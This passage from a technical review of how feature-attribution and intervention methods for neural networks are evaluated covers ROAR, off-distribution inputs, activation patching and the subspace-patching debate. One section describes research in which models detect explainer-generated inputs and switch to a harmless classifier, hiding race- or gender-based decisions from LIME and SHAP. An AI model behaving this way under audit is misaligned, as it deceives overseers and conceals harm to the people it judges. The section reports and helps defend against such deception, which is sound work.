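That success did not carry over to a newer benchmark, *LIBERTy*. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate both versions of each text from a structural causal model that they wrote. In their dataset of job applications, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the quality of the candidate. A program draws a value for each concept, and GPT-4o turns the values into a personal statement, following a given template and a persona with hobbies and motivations. To produce the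 counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recalculates its consequences with the same random numbers, and has GPT-4o write a new statement with the same template and persona. GPT-4o runs without random sampling, so no difference between the two texts comes from chance. The other two datasets concern diseases described in forum posts and violence against nurses at work. Each has roughly 900 to 1,300 pairs.

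On average across five models, explanations based on model-written edits had an error of 0.55 and put the effects of two changes in the right order 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. The best method searched for the most similar existing text with the new value, judging similarity with a network trained for the same task. It had an error of 0.34 and got the order right 74% of the time.

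Toker and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that people and language models both edit by making small changes to an existing text. Model-written edits therefore resemble CEBaB's human ones and score well against them. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's writers kept the other aspects fixed, while in *LIBERTy* changing the gender also changes education and experience, just as a raise changed the loan applicant's savings. Even an editor who knows which concepts may change as a result has to guess how much they change.

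The design of *LIBERTy* guarantees that the underlying values differ only in the chosen concept and its consequences, but the wording may differ in other ways because a small change in a prompt can lead GPT-4o to rephrase an unrelated sentence. Toker and colleagues therefore asked people to read a sample of the texts. The readers confirmed that the texts expressed the intended values and seemed to differ in only one concept.

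*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) relies on automatic checks. A model labels every concept on a list before and after each rewrite, and the method keeps the rewrite only if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed with it. Otherwise the model is told which condition failed and tries again, up to five times. The same model writes the text, labels it and is the subject of the explanation, so a blind spot in one role is likely to appear in the others. The check also misses changes to concepts that aren't on the list. In one of the paper's illustrations, a patient has a headache that gets worse in the light, and the rewrite removes the sensitivity to light but adds that the headache began this morning. If "time of onset" isn't on the list, the check misses the added detail.

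*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses a model to score original and rewritten transcripts for qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and to flag any invented figures. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests the reasons that models give for their own answers, has GPT-4o remove or replace a concept in a question and comment on whether the new question is coherent. This check catches incoherent questions, but a coherent question can still differ from the original in several ways.

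*Would this change your answer?* (2026) mostly avoids the problem by making claims about edits instead of concepts. One claim is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes how often a model misstates the function's range. Each claim predicts that the edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The benchmark counts a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, which leaves out the doubtful cases in between. Nobody has to decide whether the edit changed only one concept, because the claim names the edit. But a true claim doesn't show whether the model was misled by the meaning of "max" and "min" or by something else about the names, such as their length.

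## Inputs unlike those the model was trained on

Deleting words from a review or blacking out part of a photograph produces text or images that rarely occur outside such tests. These inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. If accuracy then falls, the model may have lost information it needed, or the input may be so unusual that the model would have failed whichever features were removed.

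### Evidence from ImageNet

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary test images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%.

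After nine tenths of the pixels were removed at random, the remaining tenth held enough information to classify most images, but the original network couldn't use it. Since random removal destroys almost all of the network's accuracy, a similar drop after removing the pixels an explanation names is weak evidence for the explanation.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It scores an attribution method, which is a procedure that gives each feature a number for its importance to an output:

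1. Train a network and compute the method's importance scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average value.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are five new networks, and average their accuracies.
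5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and do the same for a random ranking.

A good method should make accuracy fall faster than the random ranking does.

They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, generated by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label is 1 if the hidden number z is positive. The list a is zero except in its first four places, so only four features depend on z. The noise η enters all 16 features and is about ten times as strong as the signal from z, while ε is a little extra noise. Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst order, starting with the 12 that don't depend on z. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this order look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

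"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" takes the fall in accuracy without retraining in its 16-feature check as evidence that retraining is necessary, but retraining can hide a model's dependence on a feature. Suppose there are three features, x1 = 0.1z + η, x2 = 0.2z + η and x3 = η, where z and η are independent standard normal variables and the label is the sign of z. A model that computes x2 − x3 gets 0.2z and always predicts the right label. x3 alone carries no information about the label, but the model needs it to cancel the noise. If a tester sets x3 to its average of zero, the model computes 0.2z + η and is right only about 56% of the time. A retrained model can use x2 − x1 instead, which equals 0.1z, and be right every time. ROAR, which retrains after removing features, would therefore count x3 as unimportant, although the original model depends on it.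 The 12 "uninformative" features in the 16-feature check were useful to the model for the same reason, so the fall in accuracy without retraining at least partly reflected the model's real dependence on them.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model from the one explained. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This inference is reasonable, but the absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because the retrained network may rely on features that the original did not use.

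The main experiment applied ROAR to 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and two smaller collections, of food and of birds. Three basic methods, including the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, did no better than the random ranking and usually did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But two variants did far better than random on all three collections: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

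### What ROAR rewards

The sign of the scores may be one reason why such small changes to a method make such a large difference. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first and so leaves strongly negative ones in the image, which can be very informative. Suppose fur raises a network's raw score for "cat" by 1 and for "dog" by 2. In a photograph of a cat, the fur then lowers the probability of "cat" relative to "dog" and can receive a negative score. ROAR leaves the fur in place, and the retrained network can learn to recognise cats by it. In one example, Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and removed the top 90%. Accuracy after retraining was 6% lower than after random removal.

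SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad also discard the sign, but this explains only part of their advantage. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic scores without averaging over noisy copies, the results were only slightly better than random.

Blur probably explains much of the rest. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One removes scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle, and neither uses information about the model. The table gives accuracy after retraining.

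| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| One rectangle | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

ROAR scores a randomly placed rectangle of pixels as a far better explanation than randomly scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a network can learn to fill in small gaps, but it can't recover a large missing area.

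Song and colleagues then blurred the importance maps of real attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it usually improved the ROAR score. They also found that the smoother a method's maps were, the lower the accuracy after retraining, and that smoothness accounted for 83% to 96% of the variation between methods. This fits Hooker and colleagues' observation that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. The blurring experiment isn't decisive by itself, because blurring could improve an explanation by averaging out noise in the scores, but that objection doesn't apply to the random rectangle.

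The shape of the removed region can also reveal the correct label. If a method always marks the outline of a bird, the retrained network may recognise the species from the shape of the hole. Yao Rong and colleagues pointed this out in 2022 and designed a variant called ROAD to reduce the problem, but Song and colleagues found the same preference for blur in ROAD.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring features and remove the rest. One version of their test retrains only the network's last layer, to stay closer to the original. It also uses a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the passes through them, which makes the test about 100 times faster. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top features, but they retrained the whole network and found that the test barely distinguished between explanation methods. Keeping features may have the opposite bias, since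 in the CUB-200 results models reached much higher accuracy with a scattered tenth of the pixels than with the edges left around a large rectangle.

Researchers still use ROAR to compare new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels chosen by its method lowered accuracy on a set of small images to about 30%, well below the accuracy for the other methods tested. That result would be more convincing if the paper also compared how smooth each method's maps are, as Song and colleagues recommend.

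### The reply for a fixed model

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that strange inputs are a problem but disagree about why. They argue, it seems correctly, that if replacing some features changes a trained model's output, the replacement caused the change, however odd the input, because nothing else differed between the two runs. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

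Hase and colleagues argue that using inputs unlike the training data is a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from that data. The training data don't determine how the model responds to such inputs, so its response depends heavily on other things, such as the random starting weights and the developers' choice of settings.

One example is a BERT model that learns to judge the sentiment of single words. The tester removes a word by replacing it with the mask token, a special symbol for a missing word. Every explanation then compares a real word's score with that of a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different starting weights, agree on every word and both give "superb" 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The measured effect of "superb" is −0.45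 in the first copy and −0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing from the data.

### Training on inputs with gaps

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on texts with missing words, so that such texts are no longer unlike its training data. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. Unlike ROAR, the method produces a single model that developers can both use and explain, and it allows a tester to judge individual explanations. It doesn't help with a model that is already in use, unless the developers are willing to replace it.

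Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of models that had not had this training. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two similar language models, on judging sentiment and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each method, they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was closer to what the model was trained on.

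- Replacing words with the mask token, or blocking the network's attention to them, worked best. The better of these two beat the third-best method by between 1.6 and 5.5 points, depending on the model and task.
- Cutting the words out of the text was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method.
- Setting the numbers that represent each word to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token.
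- Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model, and averaging over the possibilities, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

The last result is unexpected, because filled-in text should look the most natural. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange an input is to the model, since a plausible wrong word can mislead a classifier (the spoofing problem), while a mask token mostly deletes information. BERT and RoBERTa had also been trained on mask tokens before they were fine-tuned for these tasks. Once Hase and colleagues trained BERT on inputs with gaps, the differences between the methods they retested almost disappeared.

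The measured effects also changed after this training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the most damaging words found by random search lowered ordinary models' confidence in their original answer by 55.8 points. In models trained on inputs with gaps, the drop was 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made it easier to find removals that push a model's confidence to an extreme.

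Another likely reason is that a model trained on inputs with gaps learns to fill them from context. Suppose developers also train the earlier "superb" classifier on reviews in which they hide whether the word is present. For such a review with exclamation marks, the classifier's best estimate is 0.74, the average score of reviews with exclamation marks. Hiding "superb" in one of these reviews lowers the score by only 0.06, from 0.8 to 0.74, while deleting the word lowered the original classifier's score by 0.6.

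The smaller number measures what "superb" adds to the information in the rest of the review, much as conditional sampling does. That can be useful, but it would mislead a tester who wants to know which word determines the score of a complete review.

### Models that detect removal

A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that use a biased classifier when a detector judges that an input looks like real data, and a harmless classifier otherwise. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by altering the input many times and recording the outputs, so most of the outputs they record come from the harmless classifier.

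Slack and colleagues tested this on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in US communities and loan applicants. The biased classifiers decided purely by race or, for the loans, by gender. Slack and colleagues report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not identify race or gender as important in any test case.

LIME and SHAP recorded real outputs of the model, as the reply by Hase and colleagues implies, but mostly from inputs on which the model makes no real decisions. An auditor who suspects deception should therefore use altered inputs that could pass for real ones. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) developed a way to detect deceptive models and correct their explanations. It found SHAP easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's altered inputs are more realistic.

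*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) holds that using any input from outside the data distribution invalidates an attribution. This is too strict for an audit, which may need an impossible input, such as (1, 0) in the earlier Shapley example, to separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes a milder position and recommends using a generative model to keep altered inputs realistic. The tester then has to check the generative model as well.

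### Making removal familiar at lower cost

ROAR requires new networks for every method it compares. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) instead train one copy of the model further on inputs with random gaps and use it to compare all the methods. Because the gaps are random, their shape can't reveal anything about the explanations. The tester also removes no larger a share of an input than was missing in training. If the copy was trained on texts with up to 10% of the words missing, and an explanation names 40 words in a 100-word text, the tester removes a random 10 of the 40 and repeats the test with other random selections.

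To check the procedure, Zheng and colleagues took a good attribution method, added increasing amounts of random noise to its output, and tested whether their score ranked the noisier versions lower. Their score recovered the correct order more often than earlier scores, including ROAR, on images, text and time series. But random noise also makes an importance map less smooth, so a score that is simply higher for smoother maps might also pass this check. The procedure still tests an adapted copy instead of the original model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, warns that training on inputs with random gaps may make the results less faithful to the original model.

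Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the original model's weights alone and correct its outputs. They give an example in which a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image and leave the tumour visible. They measure this kind of bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random removal:

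bias = Σ q log(q/p)

Here p is a class's share of the predictions on complete inputs, q is its share on altered inputs, and the sum runs over the classes. If a model labels 50% of the scans "tumour" before removal and 20% afterwards, the bias is 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. The measure doesn't detect errors that balance out, so the bias is zero if as many scans switch from "tumour" to "healthy" as the reverse.

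Their correction multiplies the model's raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. They fit the matrix and constants so that the prediction on an altered input matches the model's original prediction as often as possible. With two classes, this means fitting only six numbers. Across medical images, exam questions and patient records, the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model, though retraining did better on the brain scans.

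A large part of the bias can be a consistent shift towards one class, which is easy to correct. But the correction is fitted to restore the original prediction even when the removal has hidden the tumour, so a tester should check that it hasn't shrunk real effects too. The resulting explanation also describes the model together with its correction.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts an intervention as valid only if the model has trained on the altered states that the intervention produces. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, is trained from the start to reconstruct text with anywhere from none to all of its words replaced by a mask token. A text with masked words is therefore an ordinary input for it. Most language models learn by predicting the next word and have no such symbol for missing information.

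Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison covers all the changes made for interpretability, including a layer of named concepts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training with masks.

Steerling-8B's explanation method doesn't fully benefit from this training. It follows a straight line from the numbers that represent the mask token to those that represent the real word, and adds up the model's responses along the way. The model was trained only on whole words and whole masks, not on the blends in between, although the paper describes the path as made up of states the model was trained on. Replacing the word outright and measuring the change would avoid this problem but, as in the "superb" example, would measure what the word adds to its context.

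### Checks a tester can run

*BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) proposes several checks for models that use tabular data, and most of them also work for text and images. Other checks follow from the experiments above.

- **Remove random features as well.** The features that an explanation names should do more damage than the same number of random ones. For images, the random gaps should also have a similar shape, for example by reusing the gaps from another image's explanation.
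- **Find the accuracy of a model that has learned nothing.** Hameed and colleagues train one on shuffled labels. If accuracy after removal falls below this floor, strange inputs are probably misleading the model. When they replaced values with the most distant ones possible in a synthetic dataset, accuracy fell below the floor before they had altered 15% of the features. Staying above the floor proves little, however. Guessing on ImageNet gives 0.1%, so even the collapse to 0.5% would pass.
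- **Add random features before training.** Hameed and colleagues add four columns of random numbers. If a real feature ranks below these columns, it probably doesn't matter, and the tester shouldn't read much into the effect of removing it.
- **Use only valid categories.** Many models store a person's job as a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation. Replacing each column with its average describes someone who is 10% teacher and 5% nurse. The tester should change the whole field to another real occupation.
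- **Compare the predicted classes before and after random removal.** A strong shift towards one class suggests a bias like the one in the brain scans. It's worth counting how many individual predictions change too, since opposite changes can cancel out.
- **Repeat the test on models trained from different random starting weights.** If the models agree on ordinary inputs but disagree about the effect of a removal, the effect probably doesn't reflect what they learned from the data. This is the most direct test of the problem that Hase and colleagues describe, but it is too expensive for most large models.
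- **Train a classifier to tell altered inputs from the model's training inputs.** If this is easy, the altered inputs are unfamiliar, and a dishonest model could detect them as well. For a model trained on gaps, the comparison should include its training inputs with gaps.

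## Internal states the model does not produce by itself

Overwriting an activation can put a network into an internal state that no input would produce. Masked words and missing pixels cause a similar problem, but training a new model, as ROAR does, doesn't solve it for activations. Neurons, unlike pixels, don't stay the same from one network to another, so neuron 312 of a new network is unrelated to neuron 312 of the old one. Training the existing network further with some activations overwritten keeps the neurons but can change what they do. Li and Janson raise the same objection to adding dropout.

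### How swaps leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that combining two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a layer has two activations, and one class of inputs produces states that fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. One input in the class produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). A tester who combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which lies outside the disc because it is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 from the centre.

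If the states are spread evenly over the disc and the tester picks pairs at random, only about 9% of swaps land outside it. But the general version of the proof shows that swaps are certain to produce natural states only if every value of each activation can occur with every combination of values of the others. Activations in trained networks are correlated, so they rarely meet this condition. For example, if two neurons always have equal values, any swap that changes only one of them produces an unnatural state.

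Grant and colleagues then looked for such departures, which they call divergence, in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They examined three common methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs, to make a state from one group resemble the other.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces the activations with its own reconstruction of them.
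- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction, or several, along which copying part of the activations from another run changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They tested a variant called Boundless DAS.

For each of the three methods, they computed the earth mover's distance between the edited states and natural states, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud must travel on average to turn it into the other. This distance was always larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. They point out that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because the later layers may not respond to the difference.

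### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't change what later layers compute. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two activations. Raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 may create a combination that never occurs, but the next layer computes the same result. Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim. This edit doesn't affect a claim about the next layer's result, but it could mislead someone studying what one of the two activations contributes.

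They call divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that is idle in normal use, or changes behaviour in contexts that the tester didn't try. In one of their synthetic cases, a layer has four activations (a, b, c, d) that feed three units:

- unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2 = b − 0.5
- unit 3 = a + b − c − d

A unit outputs zero if its formula gives a negative number. The network adds the three outputs and predicts class A if the total is positive. Class A inputs produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Mean-difference patching adds the class A average minus the class B average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

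| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited states now count as class A, but this alone does not show that the edit supplies what the network normally uses to recognise that class. The first edited state gets its whole score from unit 3, which is zero for every natural state. Grant and colleagues attribute the flip in general to this hidden pathway, although the second edited state flips through unit 1, which natural A states also use.

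They add that the flip disappears if the tester moves the edited states to the nearest mixture of A states. This is weaker support than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network doesn't assign it to class A either.

In an extended version, the network can also predict a class C, depending on a signal from the context. The first edited B state looks like a successful conversion to class A while this signal is below 0.75. Above 0.75 the network predicts C, but for natural states it does so only above 1.25. A tester who tried only weak context signals would miss the change. Nobody can try every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend repeating the intervention in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

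### Training the edit to stay closer

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training for methods that learn their edits, such as DAS. If an edit should produce a state where one variable is u and another is w, the tester averages natural states that have both values. The penalty grows with the distance between the edited state and this average, and with the difference in their directions. The model's own weights stay fixed.

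In the Boundless DAS experiment, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing the share of swaps that had the predicted effect. On artificial data with ten classes, a modified penalty applied only to the directions under study reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. With this penalty, 99.9% of swaps had the predicted effect, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. Directions learned with it also transferred better to classes that the search hadn't used. Over 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in success on held-out classes. However, these runs mixed three training methods, so other differences between them may explain part of that relationship.

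The penalty has several limits. It reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. It also needs natural examples with the right combination of values, which were so rare in the Boundless DAS dataset that the team had to generate more. The target is an average, which may not itself be a natural state, as the average of the two A states shows. And the penalty can't help with ordinary ablation, which has no learned edit to train.

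### The subspace patching illusion

A learned direction can pass an intervention test even if the model doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 2 × h2 + h3. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal.

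Suppose the input is 1 and the tester copies information from a run with input 5. Swapping h3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But swapping along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 also gives 5. The two runs differ by 4 in h1, and the swap spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap takes its information from the disconnected unit, h1, and changes the output through the dormant unit, h2.

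Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task, where the model uses a signal about whether the repeated name comes first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the hidden activations of an MLP block in the middle of the network, which earlier work had found to matter little for the task. They also used it to find a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

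| What the tester swaps | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP block, the direction has a far larger effect than the whole block, and most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The block has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output, and a search for a direction can use any of them. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

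They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed a fact the model recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and again the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They connected this to Meng and colleagues' method of editing facts by changing one layer's weights. Such an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

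### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural variation in activations usually includes a disconnected part, so a real feature can lose much of its effect when a tester removes that part. For example, they split the direction of h3 in the copying network into a part that the output weights ignore, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so h3 keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test.

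This calculation leaves the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. The swap then gives 5, the full effect, because the output depends only on that direction, so a footnote in the reply is wrong that rescaling makes the failure worse. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is more than h3 gives. So neither version of the test can show that h3 is the real carrier in this network, and the reply's broader point still holds despite the error. Makelov and colleagues note that the two directions trade roles if the hidden layer is described with rotated axes. They answer that real networks have meaningful boundaries between attention heads and MLP blocks, which such a rotation would have to cross.

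Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Swapping the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They warn that the gap between two scores can halve without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example doesn't fit GPT-2 well, because the model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the gap would lower those odds to roughly 6 to 1. A shift that large means the single block affects the model's preference between the names, even if it rarely changes the answer.

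Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the fitting may only have found a direction that returns the other run's answer. In a later version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and this later version.

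Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap that changes the output as predicted doesn't necessarily mean that the model normally uses the swapped direction. The results with random weights and the negligible effect of swapping the whole block are better evidence for this than the split into parts. Wu and colleagues showed that a direction isn't necessarily illusory just because its effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. The two sides agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' own direction changed the chosen name in about 70% of cases. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because everything passed on from earlier layers at that position goes through it.

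### A defence of mean ablation

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend a simpler intervention in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. For each of 20 tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its mean. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections.

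Mean ablation, which fixes the rest of the network at its mean, can create unnatural states. Gao and colleagues argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the parts outside it, and that even then an unnatural state should damage performance much more often than improve it. A circuit that still works under mean ablation is therefore unlikely to work because of the unnatural state.

The argument applies to claims of sufficiency, where the evidence is good performance, but not to claims of necessity, where the evidence is impaired performance, because an unnatural state can impair performance by itself. Gao and colleagues also tested necessity and found that removing the circuits severely impaired performance, but that result needs the usual comparison with removing random nodes.

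Even for sufficiency, the protection is weaker after a search, because a search that keeps whatever performs well can find the cases where unnatural states help, even if they are rare. Gao and colleagues' search also rescales and shifts the circuit's final scores, which can repair some of the damage from ablation. They say it's unclear whether this is principled. Ablation can also help by removing contributions that push against the predicted word, as in Oskin's experiments.

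Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces supposedly irrelevant values with random natural ones. It was much harder to pass in their early results, but some of the difficulty may come from spoofing, so it doesn't show that the circuits are wrong.

They also argue that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than swaps between paired prompts. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. A swap therefore can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name, while mean ablation can.

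### Diagnostics

The most direct check is to measure how far an edited state is from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

where a is the edited activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. The library flags any state with D above 2. This threshold is far too low for large components, because natural activations with 768 dimensions typically have a D of about 28 if they follow a normal distribution. A tester should instead compare D with its values for natural activations that played no part in estimating μ and Σ.

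Mean ablation always passes this check, because the mean has a D of 0 even if it never occurs. For example, the earlier component that is always 4 or 6 has a mean of 5, a value it never takes. The distance to the nearest natural state, which Grant and colleagues also report, would reveal the problem.

An edited state's distance from natural states doesn't show whether the divergence matters. *reward-lens* classifies a flagged state as pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores, and as harmless otherwise. But a large effect may come from a pathway the model normally uses, and a small one may grow in another context. Grant and colleagues suggest isolating the unnatural part of the edit, adding it to many natural states and checking whether the output ever changes, though they warn that this can miss changes that appear only in some contexts. *Right Answer,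 Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a way to evaluate such checks by building cases where the pernicious interventions are known and scoring detectors against them.

A tester can also vary the size of the edit. In the four-activation example, the first B state doesn't respond until the edit reaches two thirds of its full size, when unit 3 switches on. A sudden jump shows where to look for a newly active unit, though it doesn't prove that the pathway is unnatural. An effect that appears only when the edit is much larger than any natural variation is weak evidence about normal use. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

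The last check is the model's behaviour outside the task. In explaining the quotation-mark circuit, Gao and colleagues treat one of its signals as constant. When they held that signal constant across all kinds of training text, the model's average prediction error rose by only about a fifth as much as when they set the attention head's output to zero.

A better test is to use the explanation to predict what the intact model will do with an ordinary input, which requires no overwriting. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and the unaltered model did make this mistake.

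## Redundant and compensating features

Removing a feature can make it look more important than it is by creating unfamiliar inputs or unnatural internal states, but it can also make the feature look less important than it is. The output may stay the same because another feature supplies the same information, or because later parts of the network compensate for the loss, so a zero effect doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

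### Two features and one output

Suppose an output depends on two features, A and B, and both are present. The table shows how far the output falls after each removal. The last column is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

| The output | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is 1 if A or B is present | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
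| adds 0.5 for each feature present | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| is 1 only if A and B are present | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the first row, a tester who removes one feature at a time concludes that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair. In the last row, each feature gets credit for the whole output, so the two effects add up to 2 although the output can fall by only 1.

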